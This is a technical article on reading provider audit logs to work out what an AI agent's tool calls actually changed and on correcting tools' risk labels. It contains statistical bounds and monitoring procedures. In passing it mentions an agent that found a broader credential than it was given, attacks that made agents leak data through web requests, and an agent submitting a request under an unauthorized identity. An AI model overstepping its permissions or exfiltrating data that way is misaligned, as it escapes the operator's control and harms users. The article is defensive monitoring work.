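Providers offer integrity checks that can show whether logs were changed after delivery, but not whether the logs recorded every call. In CloudTrail, customers have to enable these checks. CloudTrail then delivers a digest file every hour that lists the log files from the past hour with a hash of each, and includes the previous digest's hash and signature. AWS signs each digest with a private key that it uses only in that region, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

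The check works backwards from the newest digest:

1. Verify the digest's signature.
2. Compute the hash of each log file it lists and compare the result with the hash in the digest. A different value means that someone altered the file, and a missing file means that someone deleted or moved it.
3. Use the reference to the previous digest to find that file, and repeat the steps for it.

If somebody deletes a digest, the next one still refers to it, so the gap is visible. AWS says its command-line program then reports the period it can't validate. To remove one record undetected, an intruder would have to forge AWS's signature.

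A break in the digest chain can have an innocent cause. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that CloudTrail creates no digests for log files it delivers while log file validation is off. A misconfigured storage bucket or a service disruption can also delay digests, which may then arrive out of order. Log files that missed their original digest because of processing delays go into "backfill" digests, which form a separate chain, so an observer who checked only the main chain could overlook those files.

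CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour without any log files. As AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains, a customer can use this to prove that CloudTrail delivered no log files during a given period. An empty digest doesn't prove that there was no API activity, although AWS also describes it as the result of an hour without any. If an agent spends an hour deleting files from a bucket whose data events the customer has not selected for logging, and nothing else happens in that region, the digest for that hour will be empty, correctly signed and part of an unbroken chain.

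The hour in a digest is also when CloudTrail delivered the files, not when the events took place. An event from 17:58 may be in a file that arrives at 18:03, which the next digest covers.

Signed records such as these are at the highest level of Nian and colleagues' scale for log integrity, above records that are only hash-chained or that nobody can delete. But the protection starts only once CloudTrail has delivered a file. Microsoft lost its logs in 2024 while collecting them, before any such check could have applied. A valid chain rules out removal after delivery as the explanation for a missing record, but it doesn't change c for an event that was never in the log.

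### The limit on what waiting can achieve

The waiting rule in the previous section assumed that every write eventually gets a record. To drop that assumption, let c be the coverage for the kind of write in question, and let F(t) now be the share of those records that have arrived by time t. A write then has a readable record by time t with probability cF(t), and has none with probability 1 − cF(t). If q is again the probability, before looking, that the call was a write, Bayes' rule gives

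P(wrote | no record by t) = q(1 − cF(t)) / (1 − qcF(t)).

As the observer waits, F(t) approaches 1 and the probability approaches

q(1 − c) / (1 − qc).

The probability can't fall below this floor, however long the observer waits. For q = 0.1 and c = 0.9, the floor is 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%. When c = 0, the floor is q, so the probability stays at 10%. The table shows how waiting changes the probability when q = 0.1.

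| Share of records arrived, F(t) | c = 1 | c = 0.9 | c = 0.5 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 5.8% | 7.7% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.11% | 1.2% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 10% |

If c = 0.9, waiting until 99% of the records have arrived removes nearly all the doubt that waiting can remove. The same wait leaves more than half of the original doubt if c = 0.5.

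An observer can work out in advance whether waiting could ever be enough. cF(t) must now reach the threshold that previously applied to F(t) alone, which is 99.1% for q = 0.1 and an acceptable risk of 0.1%. If c is below 99.1%, no wait is long enough, and the observer needs another kind of evidence.

A second record can supply it. If two records miss effects independently, with coverages c₁ and c₂, the chance that at least one of them shows the effect is

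1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂).

Two independent records with 90% coverage each would together cover 99%, which lowers the floor from 1.1% to 0.11%. A second record that draws on the first, as Trusted Signing's bills apparently did, adds almost nothing.

Repeated calls raise the same issue. Suppose a tool either writes on every call or never writes, and the observer has found no record for two calls. If the provider loses one record in ten at random, it would lose both records of a writing tool only one time in a hundred, and the floor for q = 0.1 falls to 0.11%. But c = 0.9 could also mean that the provider always logs nine operations out of ten and never logs the tenth. In that case, further calls add no information and the floor stays at 1.1%. Many of the gaps in this section are of this second kind, including unselected buckets, missing licences and undocumented omissions.

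### Measuring coverage with test calls

Providers rarely publish c, but an observer can estimate it by making harmless calls with known effects and counting how many produce a record. Datadog Security Labs' study of Copilot Studio is a good model. The researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes, the log contained only two kinds of event related to Copilot Studio. They waited 24 hours, searched again and compared the results with Microsoft's list of logged operations.

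A general procedure would be:

1. List the operations the agent's tools can request, and set up something harmless for each to act on, such as an empty file to delete or a mailbox of the observer's own to write to.
2. Make each call under the same conditions as the agent's calls, with the same type of account, licence, region and storage bucket. Note the time and any matching keys.
3. Confirm the effect by reading the state of the service. Otherwise a call that failed could look like a missing record.
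4. Wait until nearly all records should have arrived, then search the log in the same way as for a real call.
5. Count the matched records for each operation. For those that exist, check which of the needed fields they contain.

If k of n test calls for an operation produce a record, the estimate of c is k/n. Each operation needs its own estimate. Suppose the Datadog researchers had made ten calls each to create an agent, change its sign-in settings, change its App Insights settings, share it and publish it. Based on their initial findings, all ten creation calls would have produced the expected record, and none of the other 40 calls would have. Pooling the results would give an estimate of 20%, which is wrong for all five operations.

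Coverage may be incomplete even if every call in a small test produces a record. If all n independent calls produce a record, the lower 95% confidence limit for c is 0.05^(1/n). The table gives this limit and the resulting floor for a tool with q = 0.1.

| Test calls, all recorded | Lower limit for c | Floor at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 86% | 1.5% |
| 60 | 95% | 0.54% |
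| 300 | 99% | 0.11% |

Confirming the 99.1% coverage needed for a risk of 0.1% would take more than 330 test calls with no missing records. That is practical for creating and deleting empty files, but not for operations that cost money or need a person's help. Finding an operation that the provider never logs takes far fewer calls. If five calls in a row leave no record, something is wrong with the coverage or the search.

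Test calls can miss gaps in the records that depend on details of the real calls. A test with a small request won't show that CloudTrail leaves out parameters above its size limit, and a test in one bucket doesn't show what is logged in another. Providers may also log a test environment differently from the live service, so at least some test calls should go to the live service with dummy data.

The results also go out of date. The Copilot Studio operations passed Datadog's tests in October 2025, but two failed in November. Coverage can also improve. Microsoft announced that its audit log would begin to include administrators' actions on Copilot agents, such as publishing, updating and removing them. An observer should therefore repeat the tests regularly and store the date with each estimate.

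Regular test calls can also reveal a logging outage, but a partial one is easy to miss. If a fault loses one record in ten at random, one test call a day has about a 52% chance of exposing it within a week. Ten calls a day raise that to more than 99%.

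## Working out the consequence class from the records

After matching a provider's records to a tool call, an observer decides what kind of effect the call had and assigns it one of the three consequence classes, adding the mark "outward" where it applies. This classification covers only that call, and changing the tool's standing label is a separate decision.

The following procedure turns the matched records into a class:

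1. Set aside requests that the provider refused. They are attempts, not effects.
2. List the effects of the remaining requests, counting each effect once however many records it has.
3. Read the current state to check whether each effect persists. If one is gone, find out what removed it.
4. Find out whether the user can undo each effect, with which operation and until when.
5. Check whether each effect reached another party, and whether that party saw it or acted on it.
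6. Give each effect a class, and give the call the most serious class on the list.

With the classes in the order read-only < reversible < irreversible, a call with effects e₁ to eₙ has the class

C(call) = max(C(e₁), …, C(eₙ)).

A call with no effects is read-only, and a call with any outward effect is outward. Averaging would be misleading, because a hundred harmless lookups don't offset one payment that nobody can recover.

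In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule before a call runs. Their program scores how recoverable each step is, from 0 to 1, and gives a sequence the score of its least recoverable step. External side effects score 0, and an undo that depends on a condition counts only while the condition holds. In simulated customer-service tasks, blocking calls that scored below 0.80 raised the average task reward in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject area. Reward measures whether the agent completed its task, so these results don't show whether the recoverability scores were right.

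Counting effects takes care because one effect can have several records. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* gives an example from Bedrock, a service that runs AI models. When a program streams a reply from a model, CloudTrail records the call and later adds a completion record with the amount of text processed. If the customer also logs Bedrock's data events, CloudTrail delivers a copy of both records, so one call has four records. The completion record contains the original call's request identifier, so the observer can group the records.

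A call that had an effect was not read-only, even if the effect no longer persists. For example, a tool might create a folder that a colleague deletes an hour later. The deletion is evidence that someone could undo the effect, at least on that occasion.

Sometimes the records don't show which consequence class a step belongs to. For example, an observer may know that a tool overwrote a setting but not whether the old value still exists anywhere. The finding should then be a range, "reversible or irreversible", and anyone who relies on it should assume the more serious class until someone finds out which is correct.

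### What happened and what the caller knows

The effect-history model of Trofimov and Novikov, which separates events from the caller's observations of them, helps with calls that ended in a timeout or that someone later cancelled. These are the parts of the model that matter most for classification:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| externalize(q, e) | Action q produced effect e in the outside world |
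| observe(a, s) | What the calling program knows about attempt a, where s is "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown" |
| neutralizes(c, e) | A later action c cancelled out effect e |
| dep(x ← e) | Someone produced effect x after observing e |
| survives(e) | Effect e happened, and nothing has neutralised it |

An "unknown" outcome means that the caller doesn't know whether the call took effect. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through. If it pays again, the supplier may get the money twice. If it carries on as though the payment had succeeded, the invoice may remain unpaid, and if it requests a refund, it may get one for a payment that never happened. The provider's ledger can often show whether the payment went through, so an observer should not classify a call as having no effect just because the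 agent saw an error.

A cancellation record doesn't prove that the cancellation neutralised the original call's effect. In one example, an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and tries to cancel the flight, but the ticket is non-refundable, so the money is lost. An observer who looked only for cancellation requests could wrongly conclude that both bookings were reversible.

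Even a cancellation that works may not undo everything. In another example, an agent sends an offer to a supplier, the supplier acts on it, and the agent then withdraws the offer. In the model's terms:

1. externalize(a₁, e): the agent's call sends the offer.
2. The supplier produces x, with dep(x ← e). It might order materials, for instance.
3. neutralizes(c₁, e): the agent withdraws the offer.
4. survives(x): the supplier's action stands.

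The call was irreversible and outward because the supplier's order is in the supplier's own systems, where neither the agent nor its provider can cancel it. The provider would have records of the offer and its withdrawal, and its current state would show no open offer, all of which fits a reversible call. But the withdrawal proves only that the provider lets users withdraw offers.

It helps to treat giving other people access and their use of it as separate effects. Sharing a document with a client is a reversible, outward change. If the log shows that the client opened the document, the disclosure is a second effect, and it is irreversible. If the log doesn't show this, the observer has to consider how complete the log of such events is.

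Side notifications, such as the emails a calendar sends when someone moves a meeting, are harder to classify. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes for agents' actions: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They count an intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, but if a change only notifies people incidentally, they classify it by whether the change itself is recoverable. They acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. In the three-class scheme used here, the moved meeting would be a reversible change marked "outward".

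Where an assessor draws this boundary can change many labels. Sufi reviewed 150 tools from the pair's registry and rated 148 of them. His rating matched the registry's for 75, was more serious for 67 and was less serious for 6. The registry listed 31 of the 150 tools as restorable, but he listed two. The ratings differed partly because they rested on different assumptions about whether outsiders would see the change. He rated most of the tools by approving an AI system's proposed ratings in batches, so the review doesn't show which set of labels is right.

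### Requests that changed nothing

A count of write requests can overstate what an agent did. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) gives an example from a study that used three types of task in simulated business systems. In permission tasks, the agent had to resolve a support ticket using only the caller's authority. In transaction tasks, it had to issue exactly one refund of the right amount. In clarification tasks, it had to get an answer from the owner before creating a document.

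Each type came in two versions, and two language models attempted each version twice, making 24 runs. Another eight clarification runs withheld the owner's answer. The system saved the initial state, the final state and the events in between, and checked them against the task's rules. A separately written program checked the same evidence without access to the system's verdicts.

| Task | Runs | Completed | Pass | Fail | Unknown |
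|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Transaction | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Clarification | 8 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Clarification without an answer | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 32 | 30 | 23 | 2 | 5 |

In the two incomplete runs, the agent reused a key with different request details, which caused a conflict. In the five unknown cases, the agent asked for clarification but never received an answer, so there wasn't enough evidence to determine whether it had met its obligations. A simpler check that looked only for the right final document counted all five as failures.

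In one of the permission runs, the caller was Alice, but the agent's first request named "audit" as the person resolving the ticket. The system refused it, and fingerprints of the state before and after the request were identical. The agent then sent a second request naming Alice, which resolved the ticket, and the run passed. The run therefore had one effect, which was permitted, but counting requests would give two writes, one of them forbidden. The final state shows the effect correctly but not the forbidden attempt, which could matter to whoever decides what the agent may do.

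The second checking program also mishandled refused requests. It required a tool reply for every action, but the system recorded refusals without one. Correcting this changed whether six runs counted as valid evidence. The two programs then agreed on all 30 completed runs, though this is somewhat less convincing because the correction came after the results.

Audit logs can record writes that failed. An AWS guide to investigating intrusions shows the record of an intruder trying to create a user called "adm1n". The operation name is CreateUser and the read-only flag is false, but the error code is AccessDenied. A program that filtered the log for writes and ignored the error code would wrongly report that the user was created.

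### Read-only flags

CloudTrail's read-only flag is useful for sorting a long log, but it can't replace the procedure. AWS defines the flag by the operation, not the outcome, and it doesn't cover disclosure or cost.

AWS's sample Bedrock record of a completed stream is marked read-only, yet it lists 18,694 tokens (units of text) of input and 356 of output. In its intrusion guide, AWS treats such counts as a measure of both financial cost and possible data loss. The read-only flag may be reasonable in a narrow sense, because the completion record isn't itself a request. But an observer who discarded every record marked read-only would lose the evidence of how much text the agent had sent to the model.

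The `readOnly` flag can also conflict with the operation's name. In *CloudTrail event : GetRemainingFreeTrialDays not readOnly*, a question on AWS's support forum, a customer had set up a filter to ignore read-only events and was surprised when this one got through. The name suggests a lookup, but the 2023 record has `readOnly` set to false. The record alone doesn't show whether the name or the flag is misleading. Comparing the state before and after a test call would be better evidence.

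Even a call that only reads data can send information out. Fetching a web page changes nothing on the user's account, but an agent can send private data to the site's owner by including it in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained attacks. In 29 runs, they could link an attack to a specific action. A rule requiring approval for writes but not reads would have applied to 18 of those actions. Their own rule, which also required approval for web requests made after the agent had read data, applied to all 29.

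All 11 extra cases depended on treating web requests as a possible way for data to leave. When the researchers treated these requests as ordinary reads, the total fell back to 18. The replay also could not show what the agent would have done after a refusal. It is evidence that a simple split between reads and writes misses some outward effects, but it does not show how often this happens in practice.

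### Operation names

Event names are an even less reliable guide to an action's consequences. According to *Audit log events for your organization*, GitHub builds each name from a category and an operation, such as repo.create for a new repository (a project's store of code and its history). According to *Audited actions*, a copy of GitHub's documentation, repo.access means that someone changed who can see a repository. If the change makes a private repository public, anyone may copy the code before the owner can reverse it. The owner can usually restore a deleted repository, although its event name, repo.destroy, sounds much worse than repo.access.

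Other names cover too many different things to determine a class. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, AWS uses CreateInference for any request to run a model at one of its services, whether the model answers a question or converts text into numbers. Database queries that begin with SELECT normally only read data, but they can call functions that change it. In Sufi's review, an AI system recommended the "no effect" class for a tool called browser_find because it overlooked an option that writes the results to a file.

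The same operation can also have different consequences in different places. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and tried to reopen it. The test versions of Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor. A reader therefore could not tell just from a record that an agent closed a tab whether the user could recover the draft. The browsers ran under different settings, which may explain some of the differences.

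### Comparing the state before and after

An observer who distrusts names and flags can compare the data before and after the call. This works well for lasting changes, as the experiment on Onedata's file copies showed, but it can miss messages. If an agent emails a price list to a competitor, comparing the user's files would reveal nothing, because the list doesn't change. Comparing the mailbox would reveal the email only if the sent folder was included and still held it. In a separate part of his study that checked returned orders, Gao notes that the final state didn't show whether the agent had disclosed information or whether money had moved outside the system.

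A comparison also covers only the data the observer chose to include. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with Git, a program that tracks versions of files, the documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) restored the files and the branch. But if the commit had completed a merge of two versions, the undo lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. An observer who compared only the files would have concluded that the undo had restored everything.

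State comparison can also attribute other people's changes to the agent. If a colleague edits a document between the two readings, the comparison includes that edit, and the observer needs the matched records to work out which differences the agent caused. State comparison is therefore most useful for checking whether a known effect persists. The observer needs the mail log to find messages and the ledger to find payments.

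### Whether the user can undo an effect, and until when

Audit logs rarely contain enough information to determine whether an effect is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi list three requirements for restoring the previous state exactly:

- A complete copy of the previous state exists.
- The user can write it back without help from another person.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

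An audit log that records old values may meet only one requirement for reversibility, that a copy of the data exists. Railway recovered the PocketOS data, but the deletion was not reversible by this standard because the user could not restore the data himself.

Undoing a write usually requires a copy made before the call because, as *CoAgent* (2026) points out, a write can destroy the information needed to undo it. For example, a command that deletes a database doesn't contain what is needed to rebuild the tables. The system *CoAgent* describes therefore saves whatever the undo will need before each write. External emails and payments can't be undone, so the system holds them until other agents' conflicting work is settled. An observer should look for backups, version histories and saved copies made before the call, which may not appear in the call's own log.

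The deadline is often in the provider's documentation. GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository* gives owners 90 days, but if the repository was in a fork network (a group of linked copies), the owner can't restore it until every other repository in the network has been deleted or detached. So two deletions with the same event name in the log can belong to different classes.

On GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines, GitHub warns that restoring a repository does not bring back its release attachments or team permissions. The observer should list these losses separately, because someone could set the permissions again from a list, but the attachments would be lost unless another copy existed. Only an administrator can restore the repository.

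Some effects can't be undone exactly but have an acceptable remedy. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls these "compensable" and places them between reversible and irreversible. For example, a charge is compensable if a refund returns the customer's money but costs the merchant a 60-cent fee. In a three-class scheme without a compensable class, a sensible rule is to count such an effect as reversible if the operator agreed beforehand to accept the remaining difference, and as irreversible otherwise.

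The chance to undo an effect can end before the official deadline if someone else builds on the change. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, made a second edit on behalf of a colleague, and then tried to remove only the first. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's work in the four tests where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where the edits were on the same line, it stopped without changing the file. In their Git tests, after a colleague had added a commit, the documented undo removed that commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. These were a few deliberately chosen cases, so they don't show how often undo fails.

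A finding of "reversible" should include the operation that undoes the effect, who can perform it and the date after which it is no longer available. The observer should also check whether anyone has changed the same data since the call.

### A contact-syncing tool

Suppose an agent uses a tool called "sync contacts", which its developer has labelled read-only. The observer matches 44 provider records to one call: 40 contact reads, 3 contact updates for which the provider kept the old values, and 1 invitation email. None of the records contains an error. The address book is private, and the mail log shows that the recipient's server accepted the email.

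| Records | Does the effect persist? | Can the user undo it? | Did it reach another party? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 reads | There is no change | Not needed | Not as far as the records show | Read-only |
| 3 updates | Yes, the contacts still have the new values | Yes, while the provider keeps the old values | No | Reversible |
| 1 invitation | Yes, the email was delivered | No | Yes, the recipient | Irreversible, outward |

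The call takes the most serious class found among its records, so it was an irreversible change with the "outward" mark. This holds even though 91% of the records are reads and three of the four changes are reversible.

To class the updates, the observer needs the old values, and also has to confirm that the user can edit these contacts and find out how long the provider keeps those values. If it keeps them for 30 days, the updates are reversible for 30 days. If a colleague has since corrected one of the phone numbers, restoring that whole contact would erase the correction, so the user should restore only the fields that the tool changed.

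If the user later withdraws the invitation, its link may stop working, but the class stays the same because the recipient may already have read the email or replied to it. If the email bounced, the invitation reached no one, so the class changes to reversible. The observer should still note that the tool tried to contact an outsider.

None of the shortcuts would have given the right answer. The tool's name suggests copying data, and a provider's read-only flag would at best separate the reads from the other four records. Comparing the address book before and after the call would show the three updates but not the email, so the call would look reversible. An observer without access to the mail log would make the same mistake, so the finding should list the logs the observer searched.

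The "irreversible" class here depends entirely on the record of the sent invitation, so the observer should first check that the agent's call produced that record. If a colleague sent the invitation from the same account while the tool was running, the agent's call made only a reversible change.

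## Correcting a tool's label from observed consequences

The tool's developer had labelled "sync contacts" read-only, but the call made an irreversible, outward change. A label also covers future calls, so the operator has to decide whether one observed call is enough to change it. One call is enough here, provided the invitation came from the agent's call. Changing a label from "irreversible" to "read-only" can take hundreds of calls, and for some kinds of effect no number is enough.

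### The update procedure

An operator who simply overwrites the old label loses the reasons for it. It is better to keep the declared label, the classes of the calls observed so far and the evidence for each class. The host program then works from a separate entry, the label in force. After 40 calls, the file for the contact tool might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Declared label | Read-only, from the developer |
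| Observed classes | 31 calls read-only, 8 reversible, 1 irreversible and outward |
| Evidence for the irreversible call | A mail log record with the call's request identifier |
| Evidence for the read-only calls | No write in the contacts log or the mail log after 24 hours |
| Label in force | Irreversible, outward |
| Versions | Hash of the tool's definition, version of the provider's interface, permissions of the credential |

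The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with the declared label if the operator trusts its author, and otherwise with "irreversible, outward".
2. Class each observed call and store the result with its evidence.
3. If a well-matched record shows a more serious effect than the label in force allows, raise the label immediately.
4. Lower the label only after enough observed calls without the more serious effect, and only if the operator knows the detection probability d for that effect.
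5. Reopen the label when the tool, the provider's interface or the credential's permissions change.

*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a similarly cautious starting point in a program that records and replays agents' runs. The program classes every MCP call as "unknown" and runs it live during a replay only if the operator has allowed unknown changes.

The evidence in step 2 should come from the provider or from the observer's own readings, not from the agent. Yao and colleagues apply a similar rule to approvals. They don't count a confirmation flag that the model sets itself, because the decision has to come from outside the model.

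When a tool doesn't behave as described, Shi and colleagues advise host programs to rank it lower, disable it or switch to a safer alternative. Raising the tool's label is milder because the tool stays available with a person's approval.

Lowering a label from "irreversible" to "reversible" requires different evidence, because the calls have effects and the operator needs to know whether the user can undo them. After Railway introduced its 48-hour window, an operator could have deleted a test volume, cancelled the deletion and checked the data. That test, together with Railway's account of the change, is better evidence than hundreds of real deletions that nobody tried to undo.

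For step 5, *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recommends storing a hash of each approved tool definition, because the protocol has no way to check that a tool is still the one the user approved. A changed hash is a good reason to re-examine the label, but a tool's effects can also change while its hash stays the same. Some servers load code from elsewhere while they run, and a provider can change its own software without touching the tool, as Railway did. Repeating a few test calls every month would help catch such changes.

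A tool that tries to write with a read-only credential changes nothing, but the same code starts making changes if an administrator later widens the credential. The count of calls without a write should therefore reset to zero when a label is reopened. Records of past writes should stay on file until someone shows that they no longer apply.

### Labels that depend on arguments

A tool that passes any command to a database can look up a customer or delete the whole customer table. If the tool has only one label, the label has to cover deletion, so even lookups would need approval.

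The operator can instead label a tool together with a pattern of arguments. Suppose the contact tool has an option "invite_missing", and the observer finds invitations only in calls with the option on. Those calls keep the label "irreversible, outward". Calls with the option off could get the label "reversible", but only after the observer has seen enough of them to satisfy step 4. Calls with an argument value that nobody has observed yet should get the tool's most serious label.

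Even for a simple command, the effect of repeating it can depend on its arguments. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested the command that changes the current folder in a simulated file system. Repeating it with a named subfolder changed nothing further, but repeating it with the argument for moving up one level could move the user again.

This approach works only if the host program has the deciding value before the call. A Railway volume's identifier doesn't show whether the volume is empty, so the host would have to look that up first.

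Splitting a label also leaves less evidence for each pattern. If 300 calls fall evenly into ten patterns, each pattern has only 30 calls. An observer who tries many patterns will find some that have no invitations only by chance. It is safer to choose the pattern from the tool's code or documentation and then check it on new calls.

### What calls without a recorded write can establish

One well-matched record of a write is enough to show that a tool can write, but calls without such a record can't rule it out, however many there are, because the next call may have different inputs or reach a different part of the provider's software. Those calls can only put an upper limit on our estimate of how often the tool writes.

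Suppose the tool writes on a share p of its calls, and the observer detects each write with probability d. A call then produces a detected write with probability pd, and the chance that N independent calls produce none is

(1 − pd)^N.

The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately

p ≤ 3/(Nd).

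| Calls without a recorded write, N | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% | No bound |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% | No bound |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | No bound |

The detection probability, d, combines coverage, lag and matching. If the provider records 90% of such writes, 99% of those records have arrived and the observer matches 95% of them correctly, d is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.85. The bound after 300 calls is 1.2%. An estimate of d from a few test calls is uncertain, so the operator should use its lower limit in the formula.

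A bound of 1% may still be too high. If an agent makes 1,000 calls a month, up to ten of them could be writes that nobody approved. Lowering the bound to 0.1% with d = 0.5 takes 6,000 calls, which is more than eleven years of use for a tool that an agent calls ten times a week.

The bound also assumes that future calls resemble past ones. As evidence about other customers, three hundred lookups of the same customer are closer to one observation than to 300.

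### Why an average detection probability misleads

Suppose the contact tool can make two kinds of write. The provider always logs contact updates, but invitations go out through a mail service whose log the observer can't read. The observer tests 90 updates and 10 invitations, finds 90 records and concludes that d is 0.9. After 300 real calls without a recorded write, the formula gives a bound of 1.1%.

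That figure is wrong for both kinds of write. For updates, d is 1 and the bound is 1%. For invitations, d is 0 and there is no bound, so the tool could have sent an invitation on each of the 300 calls.

Each kind of write needs its own d, so the operator should calculate a separate bound for each kind of effect and base the label on the weakest bound. Here the tool has to keep its "outward" mark until the observer gets access to the mail log or rules out invitations another way.

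### How match quality affects a contrary record

A record of a write should raise a label only if the write probably came from the agent's call. Let q be the probability, before looking, that the call wrote, b the chance that a write leaves a record that the observer finds, and f the chance of attributing someone else's record to a call that wrote nothing. By Bayes' rule,

P(wrote | record) = qb / (qb + (1 − q)f).

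The table uses q = 5% and b = 90%.

| False-match rate, f | Probability that the call wrote |
|---|---|
| 63% | 7% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

Matching by time alone on a busy account can have a false-match rate of 63%. Such a match raises the probability only from 5% to 7%, which would rarely justify a new label. Matching by request identifier should have a false-match rate closer to 0.1%, and one record matched that way is enough to justify a new label.

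Weak matches can add up, but slowly. If the tool writes either on every call or never, and f is 63%, it takes 17 calls in a row with a matching record to raise the probability that it writes from 5% to above 95%. But if a colleague works on the same contacts whenever the agent runs, she could have created all 17 records.

A test call is usually quicker. The operator can run the tool with the same arguments in a test account where nobody else makes changes, so any write in the log almost certainly came from the tool.

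### A precedent in AWS permissions

AWS already offers a tool that turns CloudTrail records into a restriction on future calls. Administrators often give a program more permissions than it needs. IAM Access Analyzer can look at what the program actually did and draft a narrower policy, the document that lists what the program may do. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes the process:

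1. The administrator chooses a user or role, a CloudTrail trail and a period of up to 90 days.
2. Access Analyzer reads the trail's events and AWS's information on when the user or role last accessed each service.
3. It produces a policy template listing the actions it found, with placeholders for the resources where an action can be limited to particular ones.
4. The administrator reviews the template, adds or removes permissions and attaches the finished policy.

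In an example from AWS's security blog, a developer, Sofía, has tested her application within the past 15 days, so she generates a policy from that period. How good the policy is depends on whether her tests covered everything the application will later need to do.

AWS documents several blind spots, and each would also affect a program that learned consequence labels from the same logs.

| Limit of policy generation | What a label based on the same records could miss |
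|---|---|
| It does not identify individual actions in data events | Deleted files in S3 |
| CloudTrail does not track iam:PassRole, the permission to hand a role to a service | A step that lets a service act with other permissions |
| For some services it shows only that the program used the service | Whether the program read data or deleted it |
| It covers at most 90 days | A job that runs once a year |
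| It also reviews denied actions | The difference between an attempt and an effect |

AWS advises customers to use CloudTrail itself for auditing, not policy generation. The tutorial *Generating a policy based on access activity* warns that a draft policy may lack the action-level information needed to complete it.

Two independent papers describe the same weakness. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) notes that a policy based on recent activity may be too strict. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) notes that log-based methods miss code paths that nothing has triggered. Its system, PrivLess, analyses a program's source code before deployment.

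If Access Analyzer misses an action and leaves out a permission that the program needs, the program gets an error and someone can add the permission. But if an observer misses a write and labels the tool read-only, the tool's next write runs without approval and without an error.

Combining the two methods removes much of this risk. An operator who labels a tool read-only can also give it a credential that can't write. If the label is wrong, the provider refuses the write and may log the refusal, which is evidence against the label. This works only if the provider offers such credentials, and it can fail if the agent finds a broader one, as the PocketOS agent did.

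### Systems that learn what tools do

There appears to be no published evaluation of a system that uses a provider's audit logs, transaction histories or event feeds to revise the consequence labels on agents' tools. It is therefore unknown how many wrong labels such a system would correct in practice, or how many correct labels it would make wrong. Researchers have tested parts of the idea under easier conditions.

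The closest test of learning a tool's label from its effects is Kovalenko and Redchych's study of 128 functions in eight simulated services, including a file system, a messaging service and a trading account. They compared each service's state before and after every call, using 800 reference conversations, 4,388 logged conversations from six models and 2,041 successful test calls. They counted a function as a write if any successful call changed the state, which gave 79 reads and 49 writes.

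One of the read labels had weak support. A weather function always returned an error, and the pair classed it as a read because its 82 failed calls had changed nothing. That label may be harmless for a function designed to fail, but a real tool that fails for lack of permission would look the same.

Comparing states could not settle which writes were destructive. The study uses that term for writes that reach other people as well as for irreversible changes. Two people and two language models labelled the functions separately, and all four agreed on 38 of the 49 writes. They split evenly on whether overwriting a file counts as deleting data. The researchers counted a write as destructive if any of the four did, which gave 24. The file-move command is among them because one annotator objected that the old path disappears, although the researchers had earlier cited that same label as an example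 of a hand-labelling error.

Correcting a label helps only if the correction affects later calls. Kovalenko and Redchych added effect hints to the functions' descriptions and found no measurable change in the behaviour of any of eight models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that models trained to ask before destructive calls, but without the tools' annotations in the training, learned to associate asking with tool names and asked much less often when the tools were unfamiliar. The host program's approval step is therefore a more dependable place to apply the label than the text the model reads.

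In *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026), language models inferred what each of 100 invented tools requires, what it produces and how risky it is. Given both documentation and records of the state before and after calls, Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced the full reference description exactly for 77% of the tools. Risk was harder to infer from text. On average, the models got 63% of the risk labels right when they saw only a tool's name, and 67% when they also had its documentation.

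Agents completed 98% of their tasks with the learned descriptions and 99% with the reference descriptions. This shows that the learned descriptions helped agents choose the next tool, but the tools' execution was simulated, so the result is not evidence that the descriptions would have prevented harm. Babu and Iyer want people to review the labels of tools that send, delete or share data.

*MCPShield* (2026) comes closest to learning over time, but it revises trust in a whole server rather than a tool's label. It tests a server with mock calls, watches real calls in a restricted environment and, after a baseline number of calls, periodically compares recent behaviour with earlier behaviour. In tests with 76 malicious servers, it raised the average defence rate from 10% to 95%. It also wrongly flagged an average of 2% to 29% of harmless servers, depending on the model.

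The system needs servers the user runs, because MCP doesn't show the user what a server did while handling a call. For a remote service, the provider's records could supply part of this information, though later and with gaps.

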